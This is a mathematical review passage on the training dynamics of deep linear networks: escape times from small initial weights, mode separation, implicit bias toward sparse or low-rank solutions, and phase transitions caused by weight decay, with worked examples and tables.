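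The speed of alignment depends on the gaps between mode strengths. The subspace of the $k$ strongest modes aligns exponentially fast if modes $k$ and $k+1$ differ in strength. If they don't, Martin and colleagues prove only that the squared error falls at least as fast as $1/t$. The same rate appears when the hidden layer has too few neurons for all the modes, because training must then separate modes of nearly equal strength at the cutoff.

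However, small weights do not come to satisfy the aligned assumption completely, because it also requires different modes to use perpendicular directions in the hidden layer. In the two-mode example, the cosine of the angle between these directions is still 0.60 at $t=2$ and 0.58 at $t=3$. It falls to 0.31 at $t=4$ and 0.05 at $t=5$, as the network finishes learning the strong mode. As it falls, the weak mode loses the part of its hidden-layer vector that overlaps with the strong mode's direction, which is 36% of its squared length. The weak mode then behaves like an aligned mode that started from a strength of $0.64\times10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, and it reaches half its strength 0.22 time units later. Such competition can explain at least part of the delay that Saxe and colleagues measured. The aligned solution still works for small weights because learning times depend only logarithmically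 on the starting strength.

Martin and colleagues' theorems cover their special initialization but not Gaussian weights. However, the early equations above assume no particular imbalance. The imbalance of small weights also starts tiny and stays tiny, so it is negligible once the weights have grown. Together with Saxe and colleagues' simulations, these two facts are good evidence that silent alignment also occurs from small Gaussian weights.

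### Inputs that are not white

Without white inputs, the conservation law still holds but the Riccati equation does not. The equation for the output layer becomes

$$\frac{dW_2}{dt} = \Sigma_{yx}W_1^\top - W_2\,(W_1\Sigma_{xx}W_1^\top).$$

With white inputs, the matrix in parentheses is $W_1W_1^\top$, which the conservation law relates to $W_2^\top W_2$. For other inputs, the matrix is $W_1\Sigma_{xx}W_1^\top$, and the law gives no such relation, so the step that produced $QQ^\top Q$ fails.

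Learning also changes when the inputs are not whitened. While the weights are small, $\Sigma_{xx}$ has almost no effect, so Martin and colleagues expect silent alignment to occur in this case too. But the network then aligns with the singular directions of $\Sigma_{yx}$, which generally differ from those of the function it has to learn, $\Sigma_{yx}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$.

*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* examines a case with one output. The inputs have a large variance in one direction and a smaller, equal variance in all others, and the desired output is the component of the input along a target vector. One simulation used 30 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 10,000 examples. The variance was 21 in the special direction and 1 elsewhere, and the cosine of the angle between that direction and the target was 0.3. Starting from very small weights, the network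 first learned the direction of $\Sigma_{yx}$, which was 64 degrees from the target. The best function in that direction removes 71% of the initial loss. The weights then turned sharply towards the target, and the rest of the loss disappeared more gradually. This second phase does not occur when the target is parallel or perpendicular to the special direction, because $\Sigma_{yx}$ then already points towards the target.

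The paper reduces the dynamics to a pair of equations but does not give a closed-form solution for the whole path. It shows that from small weights only two components of the input weights ever become large, one along $\Sigma_{yx}$ and one perpendicular to it in the plane containing $\Sigma_{yx}$ and the target. Because the imbalance stays close to zero, the conservation law determines the size of the output weights from these two components. The solution of the two equations closely matched the full simulation, and the paper uses the equations to derive the time scales of both phases. The reduction assumes so many examples that sampling fluctuations vanish.

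Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, use perturbation theory instead. They start from the case where the principal axes of the inputs coincide with the directions $v_\alpha$, so the modes separate, and assume that deviations from this case are small. They also study gradient descent with a finite step size, where stepwise learning still occurs if the steps are small enough.

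## How extra layers change the time course of learning

With one hidden layer, small weights grow exponentially. With two or more hidden layers, they grow so slowly at first that the time to escape from the origin increases as a power of the inverse of their initial size. This changes how long training takes, how cleanly the network separates strong modes from weak ones, and how parallel paths share a target.

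### The equation for a chain of factors

Suppose that a mode of strength $s$ does not interact with the others and passes through $N$ weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ in a row. Their product is $u$, and the loss is $\frac12(s-u)^2$. Each weight $w_i$ changes at the rate $(s-u)\,u/w_i$, so the product obeys

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (s-u)\sum_{i=1}^N\left(\frac{u}{w_i}\right)^2 .$$

As with two weights, every difference $w_i^2-w_j^2$ stays constant, so positive weights that start equal remain equal, with common value $w=u^{1/N}$. Each term of the sum is then $u^{2-2/N}$, which gives the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived for balanced chains:

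$$\frac{du}{dt} = N\,u^{2-2/N}\,(s-u).$$

The exponent of $u$ is 0 for linear regression, 1 for two factors, $\frac43$ for three and $\frac32$ for four, and it approaches 2 in very deep networks. For two factors, the solution is the logistic curve. For three, it is easier to follow the single weight $w$, which obeys $dw/dt = w^2(s-w^3)$. When $s=1$, we can split the integrand,

$$\frac{1}{w^2(1-w^3)} = \frac{1}{w^2}+\frac{w}{1-w^3},$$

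and integrate both parts. The time at which the weight gets from $w_0$ to $w$ is $t = G(w)-G(w_0)$, where

$$G(w) = -\frac1w+\frac16\ln\frac{1+w+w^2}{(1-w)^2}-\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\arctan\frac{2w+1}{\sqrt3}.$$

For other strengths, the fraction $u/s$ follows the same curve, but $s^{4/3}$ times as fast. The formula is shorter with four factors. For $s=1$, the time $u$ takes to go from one value to another is the change in $\frac12(\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt u-1/\sqrt u)$.

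### Escape from small weights

While $u$ is much smaller than $s$, each weight obeys $dw/dt\approx s\,w^{N-1}$. With two factors, this is exponential growth, and the product doubles every $0.35/s$ units of time, however small it is. With three factors, the solution is

$$w(t)\approx\frac{w_0}{1-sw_0t}.$$

The product then needs about 2.1 units of time to double from 0.001 when $s=1$, and about 20.6 to double from 0.000001. The approximate formula becomes infinite at $t=1/(sw_0)$. The actual weight levels off near the target instead, but this is a good estimate of the escape time. For any $N\geq3$, the estimate is

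$$t_{\text{escape}}\approx\frac{1}{(N-2)\,s\,w_0^{N-2}} = \frac{1}{(N-2)\,s\,u_0^{1-2/N}},$$

whereas for $N=2$ it is $\frac{1}{2s}\ln(s/u_0)$.

The table gives the exact time to reach half the target when $s=1$. Networks in the first two time columns start from the same product of weights, and those in the last two start from the same individual weights.

| Factors $N$ | Hidden layers | Product 0.001 | Product 0.000001 | Each weight 0.1 | Each weight 0.01 |
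|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.14 | 99.15 | 9.14 | 99.15 |
| 4 | 3 | 15.53 | 499.73 | 49.73 | 4,999.73 |

Making the starting product a thousand times smaller doubles the learning time for two factors and multiplies it by about 11 for three. If the starting product is held fixed as layers are added, depth has a limited effect on this dependence, because the exponent $1-2/N$ never exceeds 1. Adding a layer with the same initial weights slows learning more, because it also makes the starting product smaller. The exponent is then $N-2$, which grows without limit as layers are added.

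The extra factors slow learning only while the product is small. When all weights are equal, the three-factor product grows faster than the two-factor one once it exceeds $8/27$, or about 0.30. Going from 10% to 90% of the target takes 2.20 units of time with two factors and 2.01 with three. Three factors therefore produce a much longer plateau, after which the loss drops over about the same time as with two. Wendin and Altafini warn that people may stop training too early on plateaus near saddles without negative curvature, such as the origin for three or more factors. Any amount of weight decay turns this saddle into a local minimum.

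The power law also depends on the weights being balanced. If one of three weights starts at 1 and the others at 0.0316, the product is again about 0.001, but the two small weights at first grow exponentially, as in a network with one hidden layer. The product reaches half the target at $t\approx3.2$ instead of 9.14. If two of the three weights start at 1, the third grows immediately, without a plateau. The origin is hard to leave because at least three weights are small at the same time.

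### Competition between parallel paths

Suppose now that several chains connect the same input to the same output and that their products $u_j$ add up to the output $u$. If each chain is balanced, then

$$\frac{du_j}{dt} = N\,u_j^{2-2/N}\,(s-u).$$

All paths share the multiplier $s-u$, so we can again measure time with a clock $\tau$ that advances at this rate. With two factors, $du_j/d\tau=2u_j$, so the ratio between any two $u_j$ stays constant. With three factors, $du_j/d\tau=3u_j^{4/3}$, so $u_j^{-1/3}$ falls at rate 1 for every path, and the difference between any two of these inverse cube roots stays constant.

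Suppose two paths with three factors each start at strengths of 0.001 and 0.000512, a ratio of 1.95. Their inverse cube roots are 10 and 12.5, which differ by 2.5. When the total strength reaches the target of 1, the paths have strengths of about 0.977 and 0.023. Their inverse cube roots still differ by 2.5, but the ratio of their strengths has grown to about 42. The table compares this with other numbers of factors.

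| Factors $N$ | What stays constant | Final strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $u_1-u_2$ | 0.500 and 0.500 |
| 2 | $u_1/u_2$ | 0.661 and 0.339 |
| 3 | $u_2^{-1/3}-u_1^{-1/3}$ | 0.977 and 0.023 |
| 4 | $u_2^{-1/2}-u_1^{-1/2}$ | 0.995 and 0.005 |

With three factors, the outcome also depends on the initial scale. If both initial strengths are a thousand times smaller, the paths in the two-factor network still end at 0.661 and 0.339, but the weaker path in the three-factor network ends at only 0.00006. The stronger path would become infinite at $\tau=100$ if training did not stop it, and the weaker one would do so only at $\tau=125$. The stronger path therefore reaches the target when the weaker one has hardly begun to grow.

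These paths remain separate only if the network has no connections between them. In a fully connected network with two hidden layers, the middle matrix can mix the paths. If such a network has one input and one output and its matrices are balanced, the middle matrix has rank one and the network acts as a single chain. Depth can therefore make parallel paths compete for a target without gradient noise, depending on the architecture and the starting weights.

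### Learning strong modes before weak ones

Each mode has its own target and need not compete with the others, but an extra layer also increases the time between the modes' escapes. At every depth, a mode of strength $s$ escapes after a time roughly proportional to $1/s$, so stronger modes escape first. Learning shows separate steps only if the gap between two escapes is longer than the transitions themselves. Smaller starting weights lengthen this gap but hardly change how long the transitions take.

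Gidel and colleagues studied two factors with inputs whose principal axes coincide, or almost coincide, with the input directions of the modes. They divided time by a quantity that grows like $\frac12\ln(1/u_0)$ as the starting strength $u_0$ goes to zero, and showed that each mode's learning curve then becomes a step at rescaled time $1/s$. The curves approach this limit slowly, because even a starting strength of $10^{-6}$ makes the logarithmic factor only 6.9. With three factors, the corresponding quantity is $u_0^{-1/3}$, which is 100 at the same starting strength.

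Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, calculated how small the initial weights must be. Their model gives each input a coefficient $w_i^N$, with all weights positive and all coefficients equal at the start. The inputs are Gaussian and uncorrelated, and the loss is averaged over the whole population rather than a finite training set. They divide the loss by $N^2$ so that training times are more comparable across depths, which changes the speed but not the order of learning. Each coefficient then follows the equation for a balanced chain.

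Two modes count as learned in separate steps if the strong one gets close to its target before the weak one has grown much. We can take this to mean that the strong mode reaches 90% of its target before the weak one reaches 10% of its own. The solutions above then give the largest starting strength for which this happens.

| Mode strengths | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.0007 | 0.014 |
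| 1.1 and 1 | $3.5\times10^{-21}$ | 0.00009 |

Let $r$ be the ratio of the strengths. Gissin and colleagues prove that, as $r$ approaches 1, the largest starting strength falls exponentially in $1/(r-1)$ for two factors, but only as the power $(r-1)^{N/(N-2)}$ for $N \geq 3$ factors. The largest change therefore comes from adding the second hidden layer, which takes the network from two factors to three. Further layers only lower the exponent, from 3 with three factors to 2 with four, and toward 1 as $N$ grows.

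The two networks take a similar time to separate such similar modes. In the second row of the table, where each network starts at its own threshold, the weak mode reaches 10% at $t\approx22.4$ with two factors and $t\approx20.1$ with three. But the three-factor network can start from weights of ordinary size, while the two-factor network needs starting weights smaller than anyone would choose in practice.

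Gissin and colleagues extend the exponential bound to gradient descent with a finite learning rate, but only for two factors. Their proof bounds each step using the explicit solution, and for more factors the solution is implicit. For deeper networks, they give an approximate argument about the first steps.

They also prove that products of square matrices follow the same equations if every matrix starts as the same multiple of the identity and the target is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. In experiments without these restrictions, they trained products of $50\times50$ matrices, initialized with small Gaussian weights, to recover a rank-four matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. The factorized models still learned singular values one after another, whereas a single matrix ended with more than four nonzero singular values and so did not recover the target. This supports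 the qualitative picture, although the formulas do not predict the exact curves in this setting.

### Sparse and low-rank solutions

When there are too few examples to determine the function, the order of learning can affect which function the network ends up with. Training may stop once the first few modes or coefficients fit the data, leaving the rest close to zero.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) study this for diagonal linear networks in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. Each input has the coefficient $\beta_i=w_{i,+}^N-w_{i,-}^N$, which can be positive or negative, and all weights start at the same value $\alpha$. They call $N$ the depth, so their "depth 2" means one hidden layer. Among all coefficients that fit the data, gradient flow finds those that minimize a penalty $Q_\alpha$, and they derive a formula for this penalty at every depth. As in the earlier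 example with one hidden layer, $Q_\alpha$ acts like the sum of squares when $\alpha$ is large. When $\alpha$ is small, it acts like the sum of absolute values, which favors sparse solutions (those with few nonzero coefficients).

The limits are the same for two or more factors, but the approach to the sparse limit differs. For two factors, exponentially small weights are provably enough, and some problems provably need weights this small for the penalty to resemble the sum of absolute values in every direction. For three or more factors, the weights need only be polynomially small.

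Consider one training example with input $(1, 1.1)$ and desired output 1. The sparsest fit uses only the second input, with coefficients $(0, 0.909)$. The clock method from the diagonal networks with one hidden layer works here too. With the suitable clock variables $y_i$ and $x_i$, the coefficients are

$$\beta_i = 2\alpha^2\sinh y_i \quad (N=2), \qquad \beta_i = \alpha^3\left[\frac{1}{(1-x_i)^3}-\frac{1}{(1+x_i)^3}\right] \quad (N=3).$$

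The second clock variable is always 1.1 times the first, because the inputs have this ratio. To keep the final value of the first coefficient at or below 0.01, we can start every weight at 0.025 with three factors, but must start them at about $1.7\times10^{-11}$ with two.

The benefit for prediction depends on the task. If only $k$ of $d$ inputs matter and the inputs are Gaussian, the sparse solution needs on the order of $k\log d$ examples to predict well, while the solution with the smallest sum of squares needs on the order of $d$. In simulations of this task, Woodworth and colleagues found that larger starting weights sufficed as $N$ increased. They also found that two-factor networks could start from much larger weights with slightly more examples than the minimum, so the exponential requirement is most severe when data are scarcest.

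Low rank is a natural counterpart of sparsity for matrices. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) consider a symmetric matrix $W=UU^\top$ and any smooth convex loss, which may depend on only some entries of $W$. They show that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow from infinitesimal weights is equivalent to a procedure called greedy low-rank learning. The procedure first finds a stationary point among rank-one matrices. If a higher rank can reduce the loss, it adds a small component in the direction of steepest improvement and trains again with rank two, and so on. One of the assumptions is that this direction is unique at every stage.

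This result also limits what we can infer from diagonal networks. An earlier conjecture was that training from small initial weights leads to the fit with the smallest sum of singular values, the matrix version of the sum of absolute values. Li and colleagues refute it with a counterexample in which greedy learning finds a different solution.

For three or more factors, they prove convergence to a deep version of the greedy procedure only for weights that start as a small multiple of the identity, and only for the early part of training. Here too, convergence depends much less on the starting size than it does with two factors. We can calculate the difference from the balanced chain for a fully observed target with modes of strength 1.1 and 1, both starting at $u_0 = 10^{-6}$. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached 24% of its target with two factors, but only 0.1%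 with three. The two-factor network is then far from rank one. Starting from even smaller weights helps little, because the weak mode's strength at this stage shrinks roughly as $u_0^{0.09}$, whereas with three factors it shrinks in proportion to $u_0$.

### Depth and the alignment of concepts

More hidden layers do not produce a sharp change in every aspect of learning. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study how a network comes to represent a concept by the same direction in different contexts. For example, they take the vector from the average representation of red circles to that of red squares, and the corresponding vector for blue shapes. The cosine of the angle between these vectors is the "abstraction" of the shape concept. When abstraction is high, a classifier trained to recognize the shapes of red objects is more likely to work for blue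 ones.

Their linear network has $L$ hidden layers and a readout, so $N=L+1$. They assume that the readout is always optimal for the current hidden layers, as if it learned infinitely fast, and that the hidden layers are balanced. A symmetry of the data separates the shape mode from an interaction mode, which makes the shape direction depend on color. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of a mode in the matrix of inner products between the last hidden layer's responses. It obeys

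$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = 2L\gamma\,\lambda_y\,\lambda_x^{1/L}\,\frac{\lambda^{2-1/L}}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_y$ are the mode's strengths in the inputs and targets, and $1/\gamma$ is the penalty on the readout weights.

When $\lambda$ is small, it grows exponentially with one hidden layer. With two, it grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda^{3/2}$, so the escape time again follows a power law. The exponent differs from that of a balanced chain because the readout adjusts immediately. Yang and colleagues call their solution for one hidden layer "exact" but "implicit". It gives time as a function of $\lambda$ and contains a logarithm and powers of $\lambda$. The equation for more layers is just as easy to integrate, but a negative power replaces the logarithm.

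The final abstraction changes smoothly with depth. Since only the readout has a penalty, $\lambda$ keeps growing, and late in training $\lambda^{1+1/L}$ increases in proportion to $\lambda_y\lambda_x^{1/L}t$. Comparing the shape and interaction modes gives

$$\operatorname{artanh}A_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{artanh}A_x+\frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{artanh}A_y,$$

where $A_x$, $A_y$ and $A_L$ are the abstraction of the inputs, the targets and the last hidden layer. If the inputs have abstraction 0.2 and the targets 0.9, one hidden layer ends at 0.68, two at 0.78 and five at 0.85. If the targets are less abstract than the inputs, adding layers lowers the final value instead. Within one network, $\operatorname{artanh}$ of the abstraction changes by equal amounts from layer to layer.

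Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small residual networks (nonlinear image classifiers with shortcuts between layers) trained on pictures of colored shapes. Over 20 random starts, the last layer's abstraction after training was higher in deeper networks, and within an eight-layer network, abstraction increased from early to late layers. These networks violate most of the assumptions, so the results support the direction of the effect but not the formula.

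### Why very deep networks can still learn in finite time

Saxe and colleagues found that very deep networks need only finitely many more training steps than a network with one hidden layer. This result and the long plateaus both follow from the same equation, though they seem hard to reconcile.

For large $N$, the equation for a balanced chain approaches $du/dt=Nu^2(s-u)$. The time from $u_0$ to $u$ is then

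$$t = \frac1N\left[\frac{1}{s^2}\ln\frac{u\,(s-u_0)}{u_0\,(s-u)}+\frac{1}{su_0}-\frac{1}{su}\right].$$

If the starting product stays fixed, the learning time goes to zero as the number of factors $N$ grows, though it can rise first. With $s=1$ and $u_0=0.001$, the time to reach half the target rises from 3.45 for two factors to 31.5 for ten, then falls to 8.9 for a hundred. However, training takes finite steps, and deeper networks need smaller ones. The largest curvature of the loss at the minimum is $Ns^{2-2/N}$, so Saxe and colleagues set the learning rate in inverse proportion to it. In very deep networks, this rate is of order $1/(Ns^2)$. Dividing the learning time by this rate cancels the factor $1/N$ and leaves a delay of order $s/u_0$ steps.

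The table shows the approximate number of steps to half the target for $s=1$ and a learning rate of $0.1/N$.

| Factors $N$ | Starting product 0.001 | Starting product 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 22 |
| 3 | 270 | 36 |
| 10 | 3,200 | 74 |
| 100 | 8,900 | 99 |
| Limit of large $N$ | 10,000 | 102 |

The delay is finite in both columns, but it is short only if the product of the weights starts at a sizable fraction of the target. In a deep chain, this requires every weight to start close to 1. With a hundred weights of 0.933, the product starts at 0.001. With weights of 0.9, it starts at only 0.000027, and learning takes about 35 times as long.

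For matrices, the result also requires decoupled modes. Each layer's output directions must match the next layer's input directions, and the first and last layers must match the modes of the data. Saxe and colleagues tested such networks on MNIST with up to 98 hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and a starting strength of 0.001 in each mode. They tried 20 learning rates at each depth and kept the fastest. The number of training steps leveled off as depth increased, and the best learning rate fell roughly as $1/N$, as predicted. Each step takes longer in a deeper network, so computing time can still grow with depth.

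Common random initializations do not meet these conditions. When Saxe and colleagues used independent random weights scaled to preserve average signal size, the number of training steps kept growing with depth. In a product of many such matrices, most singular values become tiny and a few become very large, so most modes start with almost no strength.

Random orthogonal matrices avoid this problem, because the product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. In the MNIST experiments, the number of steps needed to learn did not depend on depth for networks with orthogonal starting weights, or for networks whose layers Saxe and colleagues first trained one at a time to reproduce their inputs. The formula does not fully cover orthogonal starting weights, because the product of the random matrices will not usually match the input and output directions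 of the data.

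## How weight decay separates one hidden layer from two or more

In a linear network with one hidden layer, the function that minimizes the regularized loss shrinks gradually to zero as weight decay gets stronger. With two or more hidden layers, this function jumps to zero at a certain strength of weight decay, and the solution with all weights at zero is a local minimum however weak the weight decay is.

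Ziyin and colleagues establish much of this by solving for the global minima of the loss.

### The loss and the balance between layers

For one hidden layer with $h$ neurons and one output, they minimize

$$L = \mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{j=1}^h U_j\,\epsilon_j\,W_j\cdot x - y\Big)^2\Big] + \gamma_u\sum_j U_j^2 + \gamma_w\sum_j\lVert W_j\rVert^2 .$$

Here $W_j$ holds the input weights of neuron $j$, $U_j$ is its output weight, and $\gamma_u$ and $\gamma_w$ set the strength of weight decay in the two layers. The $\epsilon_j$ are independent random numbers with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a special case of this noise. Deeper networks have more matrices, each with its own penalty, and noise in every hidden layer. The loss has no factor of $\frac12$, but halving both the error and the penalty would not move the minima.

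The rescaling symmetry determines how the layers share the weight. If we multiply $U_j$ by $k$ and divide $W_j$ by $k$, the first term of the loss stays the same, with or without noise. The penalty on this neuron becomes $\gamma_uk^2U_j^2+\gamma_w\lVert W_j\rVert^2/k^2$, which is smallest when its two parts are equal. Every global minimum therefore satisfies

$$\gamma_uU_j^2 = \gamma_w\lVert W_j\rVert^2 .$$

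The same argument applies to neighboring matrices in a deeper network, so the penalty is the same for every layer.

Without weight decay, gradient flow conserves any initial imbalance between the weights. With an equal penalty $g$ on two weights, the imbalance under this loss shrinks as $e^{-4gt}$. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* derives similar exponential decay for the imbalance matrices of networks of any depth.

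When the layers are balanced, $N$ weights with product $v$ have the smallest possible sum of squares, $N|v|^{2/N}$. The penalty then depends only on $v$, and equals $gv^2$ for linear regression, $2g|v|$ with one hidden layer and $3g|v|^{2/3}$ with two. If the target is $s>0$, a small positive $v$ lowers the squared error by about $2sv$. In linear regression, this gain exceeds the penalty when $v$ is small enough. With one hidden layer, both are proportional to $v$, so the gain is larger only if $g<s$. With two or more hidden layers, the penalty exceeds the gain when $v$ is close enough to zero.

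### An exact threshold for one hidden layer

Ziyin and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, the trivial solution is the global minimum if and only if

$$\lVert\mathbb E[xy]\rVert^2 \leq \gamma_u\gamma_w .$$

The vector $\mathbb E[xy]$ is the input-output correlation, and with one output its length is the strength $s$ of the only mode.

One half of this result has a short proof. When we expand the squared error, the terms quadratic in the network's output are never negative. Balancing the layers gives the smallest penalty for given products $|U_j|\lVert W_j\rVert$, so

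$$L \geq \mathbb E[y^2] - 2\sum_j U_j\,W_j\cdot\mathbb E[xy] + 2\sqrt{\gamma_u\gamma_w}\sum_j|U_j|\lVert W_j\rVert .$$

The first sum is at most $\lVert\mathbb E[xy]\rVert\sum_j|U_j|\lVert W_j\rVert$. So if $\sqrt{\gamma_u\gamma_w}$ is at least $\lVert\mathbb E[xy]\rVert$, no choice of weights brings the loss below $\mathbb E[y^2]$, its value at the trivial solution.

When the signal is above the threshold, the noise forces all neurons to contribute equally, because averaging their contributions lowers the variance of the output. All output weights then have the same size $b$. For a given $b$, finding the input weights is a linear regression with a squared penalty, which has a known solution. The balance condition then leaves one equation for $b$:

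$$\left\lVert\left[b^2(\sigma^2+h)\,\Sigma_{xx}+\gamma_wI\right]^{-1}\mathbb E[xy]\right\rVert^2 = \frac{\gamma_u}{\gamma_w}.$$

As $b$ grows from zero, the left side falls steadily from $\lVert\mathbb E[xy]\rVert^2/\gamma_w^2$ to zero, so above the threshold there is exactly one positive solution. It generally has no formula. With white inputs and $\gamma_u=\gamma_w=\gamma$, however, the learned strength is

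$$\frac{h}{h+\sigma^2}\,(s-\gamma).$$

Noise reduces the output without moving the threshold. For $s=3$, $\gamma=1$ and ten neurons, the learned strength is 2 without noise and 1.82 with $\sigma^2=1$. Without noise, the learned strength can be divided among the neurons in any proportion, since rotating the hidden layer changes neither the function nor the penalty.

If the inputs are not white, weight decay also affects the direction of the learned function. Just above the threshold, the function points along $\mathbb E[xy]$, and as the penalty goes to zero, it turns towards the regression solution $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\mathbb E[xy]$. When a network is trained from small weights without weight decay, its function turns in a similar way over time.

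### The curvature at the origin

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, shows why depth matters at the origin. For two weights and target $s$, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\gamma_w & -2s\\ -2s & 2\gamma_u\end{pmatrix}$$

at zero, with determinant $4(\gamma_u\gamma_w-s^2)$. The loss curves downward in some direction exactly when $s^2>\gamma_u\gamma_w$, which is the threshold again. The origin therefore changes directly from a saddle to the global minimum as the penalty increases, and is never a bad local minimum (one that is not global).

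With three weights, all second derivatives of the squared error are zero at the origin, so only the penalty contributes to the Hessian. If all layers have penalty $g$, the Hessian is $2g$ times the identity. The same holds for any greater depth and width. Ziyin and colleagues state the result with $\gamma$ instead of $2\gamma$, but their proof has the correct factor.

| Network | Curvatures at the origin without weight decay | Curvatures at the origin with penalty $g$ |
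|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | $2s$ and $-2s$: saddle | $2(g+s)$ and $2(g-s)$: saddle if $g<s$, otherwise global minimum |
| Two or more | all zero: saddle | all $2g$: local minimum |

The middle column agrees with Kawaguchi's theorem for the loss without weight decay. The theorem guarantees negative curvature at a saddle if the product of all matrices except the first and last has the highest rank that the hidden layers allow. A network with one hidden layer has no matrices between the first and last, so the condition holds automatically. In a deeper network, this product is zero at the origin, so the condition fails. The origin is still a saddle, but escaping it takes much longer, as the previous section showed.

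Kawaguchi inferred that bad local minima in deep networks would arise only from nonlinear activations. Weight decay, which most practical training includes, can also cause them. This does not contradict Kawaguchi's theorem, which applies to a loss with no penalty term.

### A worked example

Consider one input, one output, no noise and a target of 1. With one hidden layer and balanced weights, the loss is

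$$(1-v)^2+2gv .$$

Its minimum is at $v=1-g$ for $g<1$, so the product falls continuously and reaches zero at $g=1$.

With two hidden layers and all weights equal to $x$, the loss is

$$(1-x^3)^2+3gx^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives either $x=0$ or $x(1-x^3)=g$. As $x$ grows from zero, $x(1-x^3)$ rises to a maximum of about 0.472, where $x^3=\frac14$, and then falls. When $g$ is below this maximum, there are two positive solutions. The larger is a minimum, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between this minimum and the origin.

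To see which minimum is lower, we substitute $g=x(1-x^3)$ into the loss, which gives $1+x^3(1-2x^3)$. This is below 1, the loss of the trivial solution, only if the product $x^3$ is greater than $\frac12$. At $x^3=\frac12$ the penalty is $g\approx0.397$, and for any larger penalty the best product is zero.

| Penalty $g$ | Best product, one hidden layer | Product at the nonzero minimum, two hidden layers | Loss at that minimum | Best product, two hidden layers |
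|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.397 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 or 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | none | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* gives both thresholds for every depth. With white inputs and $N\geq3$ factors, a mode of strength $s$ has a nonzero global minimum up to

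$$g^* = s^{2-2/N}\,\frac{(N-2)^{1-2/N}}{(N-1)^{2-2/N}},$$

and the nonzero minimum disappears at $\frac{N}{4^{1-1/N}}$ times this value. In very deep networks the two thresholds approach $s^2/N$ and $s^2/4$. A network with ten factors and $s=1$ has its best nonzero solution as global minimum only up to $g\approx0.10$, but the solution remains a local minimum up to $g\approx0.29$.

### Second-order and first-order transitions

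*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Ziyin and Ueda, 2022) classifies these changes the way physicists classify phase transitions. The lowest possible loss is a function of the penalty strength, and a transition is of order $n$ if the $n$th derivative of this function is the first to jump.

In the example with one hidden layer, the lowest loss is $2g-g^2$ for $g<1$ and 1 for $g\ge1$. Its slope falls continuously to zero, but its second derivative jumps from $-2$ to 0 at $g=1$, so the transition is second-order. With two hidden layers, the slope is $3x^2$, which jumps from about 1.89 to 0 at $g\approx0.397$, so the transition is first-order, like the boiling of water. For linear regression, the lowest loss is $g/(1+g)$, which has no transition.

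Ziyin and Ueda prove that this pattern holds for networks of any width with one output. Linear regression has no transition, networks with one hidden layer have a second-order transition, and networks with any larger finite number of hidden layers have a first-order transition. The lowest loss itself can jump only in the limit of infinite depth. In that limit, any positive penalty that stays fixed as layers are added makes the trivial solution optimal, because the threshold $s^2/N$ falls to zero. This is a reason to reduce the penalty in proportion to $1/N$.

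In their simulations, the transition for one hidden layer came at about $g=0.45$, close to the predicted $\lVert\mathbb E[xy]\rVert$. For two hidden layers it came at roughly 0.15, and they had no formula to compare this with. The measured value is plausible, because by the thresholds above, with a signal of 0.45, white inputs and no noise, the global minimum changes at 0.137 and the nonzero minimum disappears at 0.163. Tanh networks showed the same two kinds of transition, as expected, since a tanh network is nearly linear when its weights are small.

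Their claim to have found the first such transitions in deep learning needs some qualification, because *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* had already described transitions in 1999. These occur in networks with saturating activations as the number of training examples grows. They depend on the activation function and do not occur for a single linear unit.

Ziyin and Ueda also propose a penalty that avoids the trivial phase by raising the norm of the weights to the power $D+2$ instead of 2. With two hidden layers, this penalty is of fourth order in the weights, while the gain from learning is of third order, so the origin is no longer a minimum. In their experiment, there was no trivial phase even at very high penalty strengths. However, the origin was a saddle, and training still took a long time to leave it.

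### Networks with several outputs

Ziyin and colleagues' formula covers only one output. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* extends the analysis to several outputs when the principal axes of the inputs coincide with the input directions of the modes. Each mode then has its own threshold, and increasing the penalty removes the weakest modes first.

The four-example data from the first section have modes of strength 3 and 1. With one hidden layer, the best network loses the weak mode at $g=1$ and the strong one at $g=3$. At $g=0.3$, the learned strengths are 2.7 and 0.7, and this is the only minimum up to rotations of the hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the best network loses the modes at $g\approx0.40$ and $g\approx1.72$. At $g=0.3$, training can end in any of three minima:

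| Modes in the network | Loss with penalty | Type of stationary point |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.63 | global minimum |
| Strong only | 2.83 | local minimum |
| Weak only | 9.80 | saddle |
| None | 10.00 | local minimum |

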